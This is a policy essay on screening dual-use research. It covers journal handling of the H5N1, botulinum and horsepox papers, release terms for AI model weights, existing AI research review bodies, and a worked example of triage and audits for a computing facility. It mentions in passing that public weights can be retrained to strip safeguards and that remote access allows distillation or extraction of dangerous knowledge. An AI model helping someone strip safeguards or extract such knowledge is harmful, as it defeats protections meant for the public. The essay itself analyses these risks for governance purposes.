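There is also good reason to suspect that journals are poor at detecting dangerous research. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the National Academies that neither editors nor referees have the training to recognize dual-use research of concern. Rappert points out that reviewers usually assume research has benefits but want evidence of its risks. They also judge one paper at a time, and each paper typically adds only a little to what scientists already know. A series of papers could therefore lead to something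 dangerous without any one of them standing out.

Scientists may also remove dangerous material before editors see it. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research or how they communicated it because they worried about bioterrorism. Only 16 percent of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to reply. But even if no one who didn't reply had changed anything, that would be about one in 40 of the scientists invited, far more than the share of manuscripts that journals flag. This could mean that journals miss a lot, or that authors have already dealt with many of the problems before submitting.

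A better test would be for specialists to reread a random sample of unflagged papers, but none of the published figures include such a check. The low counts are fairly good evidence that editors seldom see a paper they consider too dangerous to publish, but without that check they give little indication of how many dangerous papers editors overlook.

### The H5N1 papers

The main test of journal review came in 2011, when two laboratories showed that altered H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which had put an H5N1 surface protein on a human flu virus, sent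 its paper to *Nature*.

The US government asked NSABB to review both manuscripts. In December 2011, the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Only people with a demonstrated need would receive the full versions. Although the recommendation was not binding, Rappert calls it exceptional because formal reviews had rarely found anything worth restricting.

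In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work, and the pause lasted a year. At a WHO meeting in February, participants heard unpublished information about the experiments and concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full after working out how to explain the work to the public.

NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, which many people had not understood from early accounts. The board said that new information had made the research look less immediately useful to an attacker and more useful for public health. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

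One board member complained in a leaked letter that the meeting had been less about rigorously analyzing risks and benefits than about "how to get us out of this difficult situation." The board had real scientific reasons to change its mind, but the complaint is also plausible, because by March the board's original recommendation had become very difficult to carry out.

### Why withholding failed

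American policy had no category for research that was too dangerous to publish but not secret. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government generally either classifies federally funded research or leaves scientists free to publish it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classifying the flu papers would have been impractical because the scientists had done the work in an unclassified setting.

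Export law made a voluntary compromise harder. US export rules restrict sending some information about dangerous germs to foreigners but exempt research that is going to be published. Details that authors agree to keep out of a paper can lose this exemption, and the authors might then need a license to send them to a colleague abroad or show them to a foreign scientist in the United States. This was a problem because many of the laboratories with the best claim to the details were in Asian countries and Egypt, where H5N1 was infecting people. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export license before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the license in April.

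*Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that no authority was "able and willing" to decide who should see the full papers. *Science* is an international journal and Fouchier's laboratory was in the Netherlands, so no single government had clear authority over distribution. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, asked who would hold the data and how a university that received it could keep it confidential. In 2012, *Nature* adopted a general policy against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers.

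The information had also begun to spread. Fouchier had presented his main results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board's recommendation, and the journals' referees had read the manuscripts. Withholding the remaining details might still have slowed an attacker, but other experts already knew that the experiment had worked and roughly how it was done.

Withholding worked better in a smaller case. In 2013, researchers described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, for which no treatment existed. After consulting US agencies, they agreed with the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin. The researchers wanted the restriction, they withheld only one piece of data, and the condition for releasing it was clear. In a journal editorial, Casadevall (2014)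 considered an antitoxin feasible in the near to medium term.

The case also shows a drawback of secrecy. In 2015, government scientists reported that an existing antitoxin neutralized the toxin after all. Other laboratories might have discovered this sooner if they had been able to study the sequence.

### Horsepox and the next journal

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by a Canadian team that had made horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox and appears to be extinct in nature. The team wanted to use it in a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics worried that someone might use a similar method to recreate smallpox without access to the existing stocks.

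Other journals had declined the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it, though not necessarily for security reasons, since journals refuse most of what they receive. As in the smallpox case that Nightingale describes, refusal changed where and when the paper appeared but did not prevent publication. *PLOS ONE* had its own committee for dual-use research, which concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

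Even if several journals each judge a paper honestly, a determined author needs only one to accept it. If each of five journals independently had an 80 percent chance of rejecting a dangerous paper, an author who tried all five would have a 67 percent chance of publishing it. This example exaggerates the problem, because editors share many standards and so their decisions aren't independent. But adding another careful journal does little to stop an author who can submit elsewhere.

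Rejecting the horsepox paper would also have come too late to hide that the experiment was possible. The team had told WHO's smallpox advisory committee about the work in 2016, and reporters had written about it in 2017. A journal could only have kept the details out of its own pages.

### Preprints and the 2026 policy

Authors can also avoid journals at first by posting a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues warn in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) that this removes a late opportunity to catch dangerous information, and that nobody can redact a paper after it has spread from a public server. The Boston University coronavirus hybrid became public through a preprint.

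Preprint servers could become a useful checkpoint because a few host most life-science preprints. Persuading those few to screen papers would be much easier than persuading thousands of journals. Greene and colleagues found that some servers already take steps to manage these risks, while others may not. But speed is one of the main attractions of preprints, so a server that held papers for a long security review would probably lose authors to competitors.

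WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, which summarizes a September 2025 meeting of publishers and editors, identifies these alternative routes as a weakness and calls for better management of sensitive data and code. Journals have traditionally focused on a paper's text, but in computational work the attached files may be more useful to an attacker.

The United States Government's July 2026 policy invites publishers to set up review procedures but does not require them to. Authors must describe their precautions, any limits on information that came with their funding, and the status of the local review, but only if a journal asks them to identify potential DGOF research in their cover letters.

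The Constitution may be one reason the policy regulates publication lightly. According to the National Academies, the First Amendment strongly limits the government's power to restrict publication of research it didn't fund, and may limit that power even for research it did. The policy relies more on planning. Before receiving funding, researchers accept any limits on sharing information and any duty to warn publishers early. At that point, the government has the most influence and the results don't yet exist.

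At the 2008 meeting, many editors said they were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and asked for review from the start of a project. The National Academies found that acting early is likely to be more effective than acting at publication. However, an early publication plan may not cover dangerous results that come as a surprise. The Australian team that made the vaccine-resistant mousepox was trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents, so a plan written at the start would probably have contained nothing useful.

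### The case for openness

Many scientists object to any restriction on publishing results. Other researchers have to be able to repeat an experiment to find its mistakes, and open publication can warn health agencies about a threat and help them prepare. Campbell argued that redaction prevents proper peer review and follow-up work. He also thought that young scientists might avoid a field if they were unsure whether they could publish and get credit, which would leave fewer people able to respond to an outbreak.

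The objection is strongest when secrecy keeps a mistake from being found. Some commentators told the National Academies that the mousepox paper was less useful to someone intending harm than it first seemed, which scientists could establish because the work was public.

Imperiale and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, reply that there are options between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. Slowing access to a dangerous method can give others time to develop a defense. They accept that nobody can control information completely, but think delay could still discourage or hinder some attackers. Even if few papers are risky, it's worth having a plan for them, because a single successful misuse could do enormous harm.

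Rappert adds that science is less open than its defenders suggest, since researchers often withhold results for commercial reasons. He also notes that written instructions are seldom enough to repeat difficult laboratory work, which also takes practical skill. This need for skill supports both withholding details, which can slow an attacker, and publishing them, which gives away less than it seems to.

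For biology papers, the best policy is probably to publish nearly everything and occasionally delay a specific detail for a stated reason and a limited time. The balance is different for a trained AI model because its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, are closer to a finished product than to a description of one. The reader of a virology paper still needs a laboratory and months of skilled work, whereas someone with suitable computers can run a downloaded model the same day and can also retrain it to remove its safeguards.

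### Release terms for AI models

A shared computing facility would have two advantages over a journal. It could set the terms of release before a run starts, and it would already hold the finished model. But it could not control everything that a project produces equally well:

| Output | How well the operator can hold it | Possible release terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Well, until someone copies them off the site | They stay at the facility until testing is complete |
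| Code and training data | Partly, because the applicant brought much of it and may have copies | The applicant agrees in advance which parts to keep private |
| Papers and test results | Poorly, because people remember what they learned | Publication by a fixed date unless reviewers object in writing |

The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so the operator can limit how much data leaves the site and investigate any unusually large transfer. But a new training method may fit in a short email. If the method is the main danger, withholding the weights will achieve little, and reviewers have to consider that before they approve the run.

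The approval should state which tests the finished model must take and what happens at each level of risk. A low-risk model could go to the applicant, who could publish the weights. A riskier one might be available only for remote use, so that people could send it questions but not copy it. The operator would keep the most dangerous models in storage, with access only for named safety researchers, or delete them. The applicant would know these possibilities before spending millions of dollars on the run. NSABB, by contrast, had to work out its terms after both papers were finished.

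Any release should cover the exact version that the staff tested. Further training may change what the model can do, so a version trained after the tests should be tested again.

The rules also need to specify what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. A paper should be published by default, because otherwise a slow office could suppress research without giving a reason. Model weights should stay at the facility by default, because nobody can take back a public release. The applicant would need protection against endless delay, such as an appeal to a second panel and, if it is safe, continued use of the model on site in the meantime.

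Remote use would solve much of the distribution problem that NSABB could not solve. Outside researchers could test a model on the facility's machines, so nobody would have to send them a copy and trust them to protect it. Independent experts could also check the developer's claims, which partly answers the objection from open science. Some research requires looking inside the model, so the facility would have to offer that access too. However, researchers would depend on the facility's permission, and requests from non-member countries might not be considered fairly. Export law could still be an obstacle, so the members should specify in their founding agreement which foreign researchers may use a restricted model.

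Remote use also leaks information. A user can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it, or ask it directly for dangerous knowledge. The operator can make both harder by recording and limiting use, but a model too dangerous for anyone to query shouldn't be available remotely.

An author refused by one journal can submit to a more permissive one, and the facility would still face a similar problem. If it had several sites, an applicant refused at one could try another, so all of them should use the same release rules and share a confidential record of refusals. An applicant could also train a similar model outside the system and publish it. The facility couldn't prevent that, and withholding its own version would then do little good.

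Reviewers should be able to lift a restriction when an equally capable model is already public. They should require test results that show this rather than rely on the applicant's word. They should also compare the two models on the ability that led to the restriction, since a public model may match a restricted one in general but be much worse at, for example, planning a cyberattack.

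## AI proposal review in practice and a worked screening example

A few institutions already review AI research, though none does so for a facility that enforces international limits. Most look for several kinds of harm, not just misuse. Their records still give some idea of how well applicants describe the risks of their own work and how rarely reviewers reject proposals.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

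Many American university boards that review experiments on people decline to review AI projects that have no human subjects. Under federal rules, they are also not supposed to consider the long-term effects of applying what researchers learn. Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to consider those effects. Researchers who win a grant from the university's main AI institute can't receive the money until they complete the review. That makes the ESR a fairly close model for a facility that withholds computing time until a review is complete.

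Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the review process in *ESR*. Each applicant writes a statement, often about a page long, on the project's risks to society and how the team will reduce them. The institute judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund to the panel. At least two professors from different fields read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but the applicant never sees the score. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals, and its chairs then work out changes with the researchers. The institute makes the final decision. Margaret Levi, one of the chairs, calls this "more of a collaborative than a compliance model" in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*.

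The ESR handled 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and it eventually supported every project.

On 26 of the 35 small grants, panelists raised a risk that the applicants hadn't mentioned. Most of these applicants were probably not hiding anything, since 92 percent of the researchers interviewed afterward had never been through a structured ethics review outside the ESR. An outside reader can therefore find risks that honest applicants miss, although a panel asked to look for risks will usually find some.

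Many early statements named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organizers changed the form to make applicants also explain what they would do about each risk. A computing facility could add the same requirement at no cost.

The ESR was fairly gentle about potential misuse. One team wanted to train a model on satellite images and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use it for surveillance, but argued that such governments could already build their own. The panelists replied that naming the danger did little to prevent it, then approved the project without requiring an answer. Another team was developing a sensor to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could abuse. After some discussion, the researchers promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in all their papers. That promise may influence other engineers, but it wouldn't stop an employer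 from leaving the protections out.

In a survey of the small-grant projects, 58 percent of respondents said the ESR had influenced their project's design. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had already made, though one of them had changed the project's main research question. Bernstein and colleagues, who helped create the ESR, point out that they had no measurements from before the review and that some people had applied because of it. The results are good evidence that researchers will tolerate this kind of review, but weaker evidence that it makes research safer. They also don't show what happens when a panel wants to stop a project and the applicant refuses to change it.

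By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that 61 percent of the AI institute's projects carried a risk of deliberate misuse. Asking applicants whether their project could be misused is therefore almost useless for triage, because most would have to answer yes. A screening body needs a narrower question, such as whether the project would give an attacker a serious ability that public tools don't already provide.

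The most instructive case in the letter concerned software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the form, the researchers realized that someone could use the same software to find poisons. They offered to publicize its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They asked the ESR for help, and it began developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The process worked well in that the form led honest researchers to find the problem themselves, but nobody, including the reviewers, had a ready solution.

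### Ethics flags at AI conferences

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference accepted several papers that year subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. These reviews take place after researchers have finished most or all of the work.

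To find out whether a late objection changes research, Nishi and colleagues studied ICLR, a similar conference that publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Among 47,893 submissions, they found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review. They then searched for flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that the authors had later made public in a new version. They found 446 and compared the versions by hand:

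| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34% |
| A change to the research or its safeguards | 76 | 17% |

Useful changes included removing details that identified people, restricting access to data and adding safety tests. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after their papers were rejected. One author told the researchers that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers."

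The study leaves out people who abandoned a project because of a flag, so it probably understates the effect somewhat. It also can't show that the flag caused the changes in the 76 revised papers. The flags covered fairness, privacy and research practice as well as harmful uses, so the 17 percent doesn't measure how authors respond to misuse concerns in particular. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers lose most of their influence once the applicant no longer needs their approval.

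Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before researchers collect data and run experiments. They also want authors to confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent reviewer would then examine the same concern without seeing the first reviewer's identity, scores or text. A computing facility could handle repeat applications the same way, so that a new panel would consider the earlier concern without being bound by the earlier decision.

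### Public computing programs and research funders

EuroHPC and the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) allocate time on computers, so they are closer to a shared computing facility. They mainly judge whether the research is sound and whether it suits the machines. A dangerous project can easily pass these merit tests. For example, a well-designed study of how viruses escape vaccines might score highly on both.

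Applicants for ordinary research grants also have little reason to mention the harm their work might do. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that American, British and European funders ask applicants about the effects of their work, but mostly about how it will benefit the public and meet society's needs.

Horizon 2020, the European Union's research program until 2020, had a separate ethics review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes its procedure for two large grant schemes. Every applicant filled in a checklist that covered misuse among many other topics. After the scientific evaluation, at least two outside experts screened proposals in line for funding for ethics issues, and the most serious cases went on to a deeper assessment. One scheme sent most of its successful proposals straight to the experts, while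 staff at the other first decided which proposals needed expert screening. In both schemes, someone other than the applicant normally checked the proposal, even if the applicant had declared no problem.

### German committees and security-relevant research

Germany has the broadest system for reviewing research in all subjects, including computer science, for possible misuse. Universities and research institutes have set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research, known by their German initials as KEFs. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. The committees' votes are advisory, and the researcher remains responsible for deciding whether to go ahead.

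In four surveys, institutions reported 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, and the committees advised outright against nine of them. The true number of cases is higher, because many institutions didn't reply. Still, the reported cases average about 16 a year for the whole country, so a typical committee may see one only every few years, which gives its members little practice. Their colleagues may not know the committee exists, either. In the surveys, contact people rated their committee's visibility below 50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

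The most recent survey covered 30 projects from 2022 and 2023. Only two were listed as computer science, although half of the replies didn't name a subject. The committees took between one week and three months per case. They advised against two projects outright, one because it amounted to cooperation on weapons and the other because the Chinese partners were known to work with the Chinese military. Both decisions depended on who was involved and why, which is usually easier to establish than what a new result might make possible.

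Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's teaching cases also include AI projects. One uses AI to find and repair software flaws, which criminals could exploit before anyone fixes them. In another, researchers changed the settings of software that normally screens drug candidates for toxicity so that it searched for poisons instead. Within hours it identified thousands of possible poisons, most of them previously unknown. Most of these molecules would still need synthesis and testing before anyone knew whether they could serve as weapons. But a reviewer who looked only at the software's original purpose would have missed the danger.

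The national committee that supports the KEFs gives them questions to consider instead of fixed limits. Some would suit AI proposals well: whether the risk is new or already arises from published work, whether the committee has the expertise to judge it, what harm might follow if the research didn't happen, and whether the committee should review the proposal again when the risks are easier to assess.

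### Proposals to extend dual-use review to AI

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) calls for extending DURC review to AI. Brenneis argues that AI is hard to govern, so researchers should consider misuse early, particularly when they work on language models. The article recommends checklists, registering research plans in advance, and ethics committees modeled on those in medicine, with procedures designed for AI. This approach relies heavily on scientists governing themselves. The German experience suggests that self-governance can produce useful advice, but a computing facility that enforces a treaty would need reviewers who can reject proposals.

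Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that a technology built for civilian use may later be put to military use, whatever its inventors intended. A screening body can therefore consider an applicant's good intentions but can't decide the case on them alone.

The most detailed recent procedure comes from the research organization RAND. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing a project before, during and after the research. Reviewers rate the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, then look up the two ratings on a grid that sorts projects into no, some, major or critical risk. Low-risk work proceeds freely, higher-risk work may proceed with limits on what the team publishes, and in rare cases the institution stops the project. RAND designed the procedure for its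 own biosecurity research, including work on AI in biology, and the procedure covers only dangerous information. The grid would make panels more consistent, but two reviewers can still disagree about whether to rate the probability or impact of misuse as a 2 or a 4.

None of these proposals was written for people who control the machines. The existing systems also differ in whether they look for misuse at all:

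| Review | What it mainly judges | Does it look for misuse? | What can it withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ESR | Harm to society | Yes, among other risks | A recommendation to release the grant |
| NeurIPS and ICLR | Scientific merit, with a separate ethics review | Only if someone raises it | Publication at that conference |
| EuroHPC and NAIRR | Scientific merit and technical fit | Not as a main test | Machine time |
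| Horizon 2020 | Scientific merit, then ethics | Yes, as one topic on a checklist | The grant |
| German KEFs | Misuse, and compliance with the institution's principles | Yes | Nothing, because their votes are advisory |

The programs that control computers therefore pay the least attention to misuse. A shared facility would have to control its computers as these programs do, but also ask the questions that the ESR and the KEFs ask.

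### A year of screening

To estimate how many people screening would take, suppose a facility receives 2,000 proposals a year and ought to refuse 20 of them. Its staff sort the proposals quickly, flag the suspicious ones for full review and clear the rest. They flag 90 percent of the proposals that should be refused and 10 percent of the others. These figures are invented, but they show which assumptions matter most.

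| | Should be refused | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for full review | 18 | 198 | 216 |
| Cleared at triage | 2 | 1,782 | 1,784 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

In this example, triage is right 90 percent of the time, but only one in 12 flagged proposals deserves refusal, because acceptable proposals are so much more common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the bad ones. Reviewers will therefore clear 11 proposals for each one they refuse, and may start to expect that the next one is fine.

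If each full review takes 20 hours of reviewers' time, the 216 reviews take 4,320 hours. A full-time reviewer might have about 1,500 hours a year for this work after holidays, training and meetings, so the facility needs about three reviewers. Triage would take another 2,000 hours at an hour per proposal.

The number of reviewers depends mostly on the false alarms:

| False alarms among acceptable proposals | Full reviews | Share that deserve refusal | Hours | Reviewers |
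|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 216 | 1 in 12 | 4,320 | About 3 |
| 30% | 612 | 1 in 34 | 12,240 | About 8 |
| 100% (no triage) | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 40,000 | About 27 |

A facility that planned for the workload in the first row but got the one in the second would have three people doing the work of eight. They could let a queue build up or spend about seven hours on each proposal instead of 20.

More false alarms can still be worth the extra work. Suppose that flagging 30 percent of the acceptable proposals let the staff catch both of the bad ones they had missed. The facility would do 398 extra reviews, or nearly 4,000 hours of work for each additional refusal. That is a lot of work to prevent minor harm, but well worth it to stop a project that might have helped someone start a pandemic. The members should therefore decide how cautious triage should be and how many staff it needs at the same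 time, and provide those staff.

These calculations also assume that full review is always correct. If reviewers wrongly approved three of the 18 bad proposals that reached them, the facility would let through five in total, and most of those errors would come from full review rather than triage.

### When applicants hide the danger

The 90 percent detection rate assumes that applicants describe their work honestly. Triage can't distinguish a perfectly disguised proposal from a harmless one, so it would flag both at the same rate, 10 percent.

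If half of the 20 bad applicants disguised their proposals this well, triage would catch nine of the ten undisguised proposals and one of the ten disguised ones. Misses would rise from two to ten. Full reviews would fall only slightly, from 216 to 208, so the year would look normal to the facility's managers. If all 20 disguised their proposals, triage would catch two and miss 18.

In practice, disguises are seldom perfect, and each fact the operator can check for itself makes a disguise harder to maintain. But a detection rate measured on honest applicants is a poor guide to how triage would perform against dishonest ones. The facility could get a better estimate by having its own experts submit disguised test proposals and counting how many the staff catch.

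### What audits can find

Audits can catch bad proposals that triage missed. If the facility audits 25 percent of cleared proposals, the highest rate US policy mentions for negative attestations, it does 446 audits a year. Suppose an audit detects a bad proposal half the time. Each missed proposal then has a 12.5 percent chance of being caught (0.25 × 0.5). With two misses a year, audits catch an average of one bad proposal every four years.

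These audits are an inefficient way to find bad proposals. If each audit takes five hours, the year's audits take 2,230 hours, which works out to 8,920 hours for each bad proposal found. Full review after triage takes 240 hours for each one. At 20 hours per audit, the auditors would need twice as many hours as the whole review panel.

A year without any findings is also weak evidence that triage missed nothing. If triage missed two bad proposals, the audits have a 77 percent chance of finding neither. If it missed ten, they still have a 26 percent chance of finding none. After several years without findings, an official might reasonably conclude that the audits were a waste of money and end them, which would remove the main reason for applicants to be honest.

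The better argument for audits is that they deter lying, especially by people who would have to do it repeatedly. An applicant who makes one false declaration has a 12.5 percent chance of being caught. The chance of being caught at least once rises to about 33 percent for three false declarations (1 − 0.875³) and about 74 percent for ten. This assumes that audit outcomes are independent. In practice, a disguise that fools an auditor once may well fool the same auditor again, so the real chances of catching someone who lies repeatedly would be lower.

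Whether a 12.5 percent risk of getting caught deters an applicant depends on the penalty. If an applicant gains $10 million from a run the facility should have refused, lying pays on average unless getting caught costs more than $70 million. A company that expects to need the machines for years could easily lose that much if the facility excluded it. But exclusion means little to an applicant who needs only one run, or to a government with its own chips. With those applicants, the facility has to rely on catching the problem before the run starts.

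The facility can target its audits better without extra staff. Suppose 400 of the cleared jobs are unusually large. Auditing 60 percent of those and 15 percent of the other 1,384 takes 448 audits, almost the same as before, but raises the chance of catching a bad proposal among the large jobs from 12.5 to 30 percent. The facility should keep auditing some small jobs, because otherwise applicants would quickly learn that small jobs aren't audited. It should also finish each audit before the operator releases the results, since nobody can undo a release.

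### One proposal from declaration to release

Many proposals will be neither clearly good nor clearly bad, although the numbers above were calculated as if each were one or the other. In a hypothetical example, a university team wants to train a model on genetic sequences to predict which mutations will let flu and coronaviruses escape existing vaccines. Vaccine makers could use the predictions to update their products sooner, but someone else could use them to choose mutations for a more dangerous virus. The July 2026 US policy would normally exempt the project because it is purely computational.

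The model would have 3 billion weights and would learn from 1 trillion units of sequence data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each unit of data, which gives 1.8 × 10^22 operations. Training would take about 40 hours on 250 H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

In its first declaration, the team acknowledges that someone could misuse the model but calls this unlikely because making a virus takes a laboratory. The staff return the declaration because it doesn't include any safeguards or explain what the team will do with the finished model. In the second version, the team says it needs to identify 80 percent of the mutations that helped flu escape vaccines in past seasons, and discloses that it plans to publish the weights. The staff accept this version as complete, which doesn't mean they have judged the project safe.

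Triage takes a few minutes. The staff flag the proposal because the work would use more than 10^22 operations and because the data files contain genomes of viruses that infect people, though either fact would have been enough. If the team had described the work as designing industrial enzymes, the amount of computing would still have led to a full review, and the staff would probably have found the virus genomes when they scanned the files.

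The panel then has to decide whether the model would add much to what an attacker can already do. Participants at the National Academies workshop on computational biology suggested judging such models on criteria that included predictive power, ability to design new sequences and ease of use. The staff test the best public model on mutations scientists have already described, and it performs much worse than the team's target. A model that met the target would therefore give both researchers and attackers a capability they don't have now.

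Before voting, the panel asks for a smaller experiment. The team trains a small version of the model on data without any human viruses, which takes about 24 minutes and a hundredth of the computing of the full run. The small model fails to identify most of the known flu mutations. This supports the team's claim that it needs virus data, although it doesn't prove that a full-size model would also fail. But the team can't explain why it needs every virus, so the panel limits the human viruses in the data to influenza and coronaviruses.

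On a grid like RAND's, the panelists rate misuse as unlikely but its possible impact as very high, so they treat the project as a major risk. Four of the five vote to approve it with conditions, because better vaccines could save many lives and the facility can keep control of the model. The fifth votes to refuse it, arguing that others would see that the method works and could repeat it elsewhere. This objection is serious, and the conditions don't fully address it.

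The written approval sets these conditions:

- The run may use up to 2 × 10^22 operations and only the approved data.
- The weights stay at the facility.
- The staff test the model after each quarter of the run, using published data on viruses that the team has no need to study.
- The run pauses if the model beats the best public model on that test by more than ten percentage points.
- The team reports any other unexpected ability to a named official within 24 hours.

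The third and fourth conditions address the panel's main uncertainty. A model trained on data about flu and coronaviruses may also learn general rules that apply to other viruses, and nobody can predict how much.

The first two tests are uneventful. After three-quarters of the run, about 30 hours in, the model beats the public one by 14 points, and the operator's software pauses the job. The panel meets again. The team wants to finish, since it has already used most of its computing time. But the model now identifies 82 percent of the past flu mutations, which meets the target in the declaration. The panel ends the run because the last quarter would probably make the model more dangerous, and the team hasn't shown that it needs a better one. Without a stated target, the panel would have found it much harder to explain why the model was good enough.

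The panel's last decision is what the team may release. It doesn't allow the team to publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could search for dangerous mutations in private. It allows the paper, which describes the method in general terms and reports the model's accuracy but leaves out the ranked list of mutations that haven't yet appeared in nature. Vaccine makers can submit sequences of already circulating viruses to the facility and receive predictions about them.

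The operator limits even this access, restricting both the number of requests and the kinds of sequences it accepts. Without these limits, a user could try thousands of variations and keep the most evasive, which would turn a prediction tool into a design tool. The panel will reconsider the restrictions after a year, or sooner if a public model matches this one on the same test.

A case like this would take much longer than 20 hours. Five panelists spending eight hours each on the file would use 40 hours before the second meeting and the release decision. If 22 of the year's 216 flagged proposals took 100 hours each and the rest took 20, the total would rise from 4,320 hours to 6,080, and the facility would need about four reviewers instead of three.
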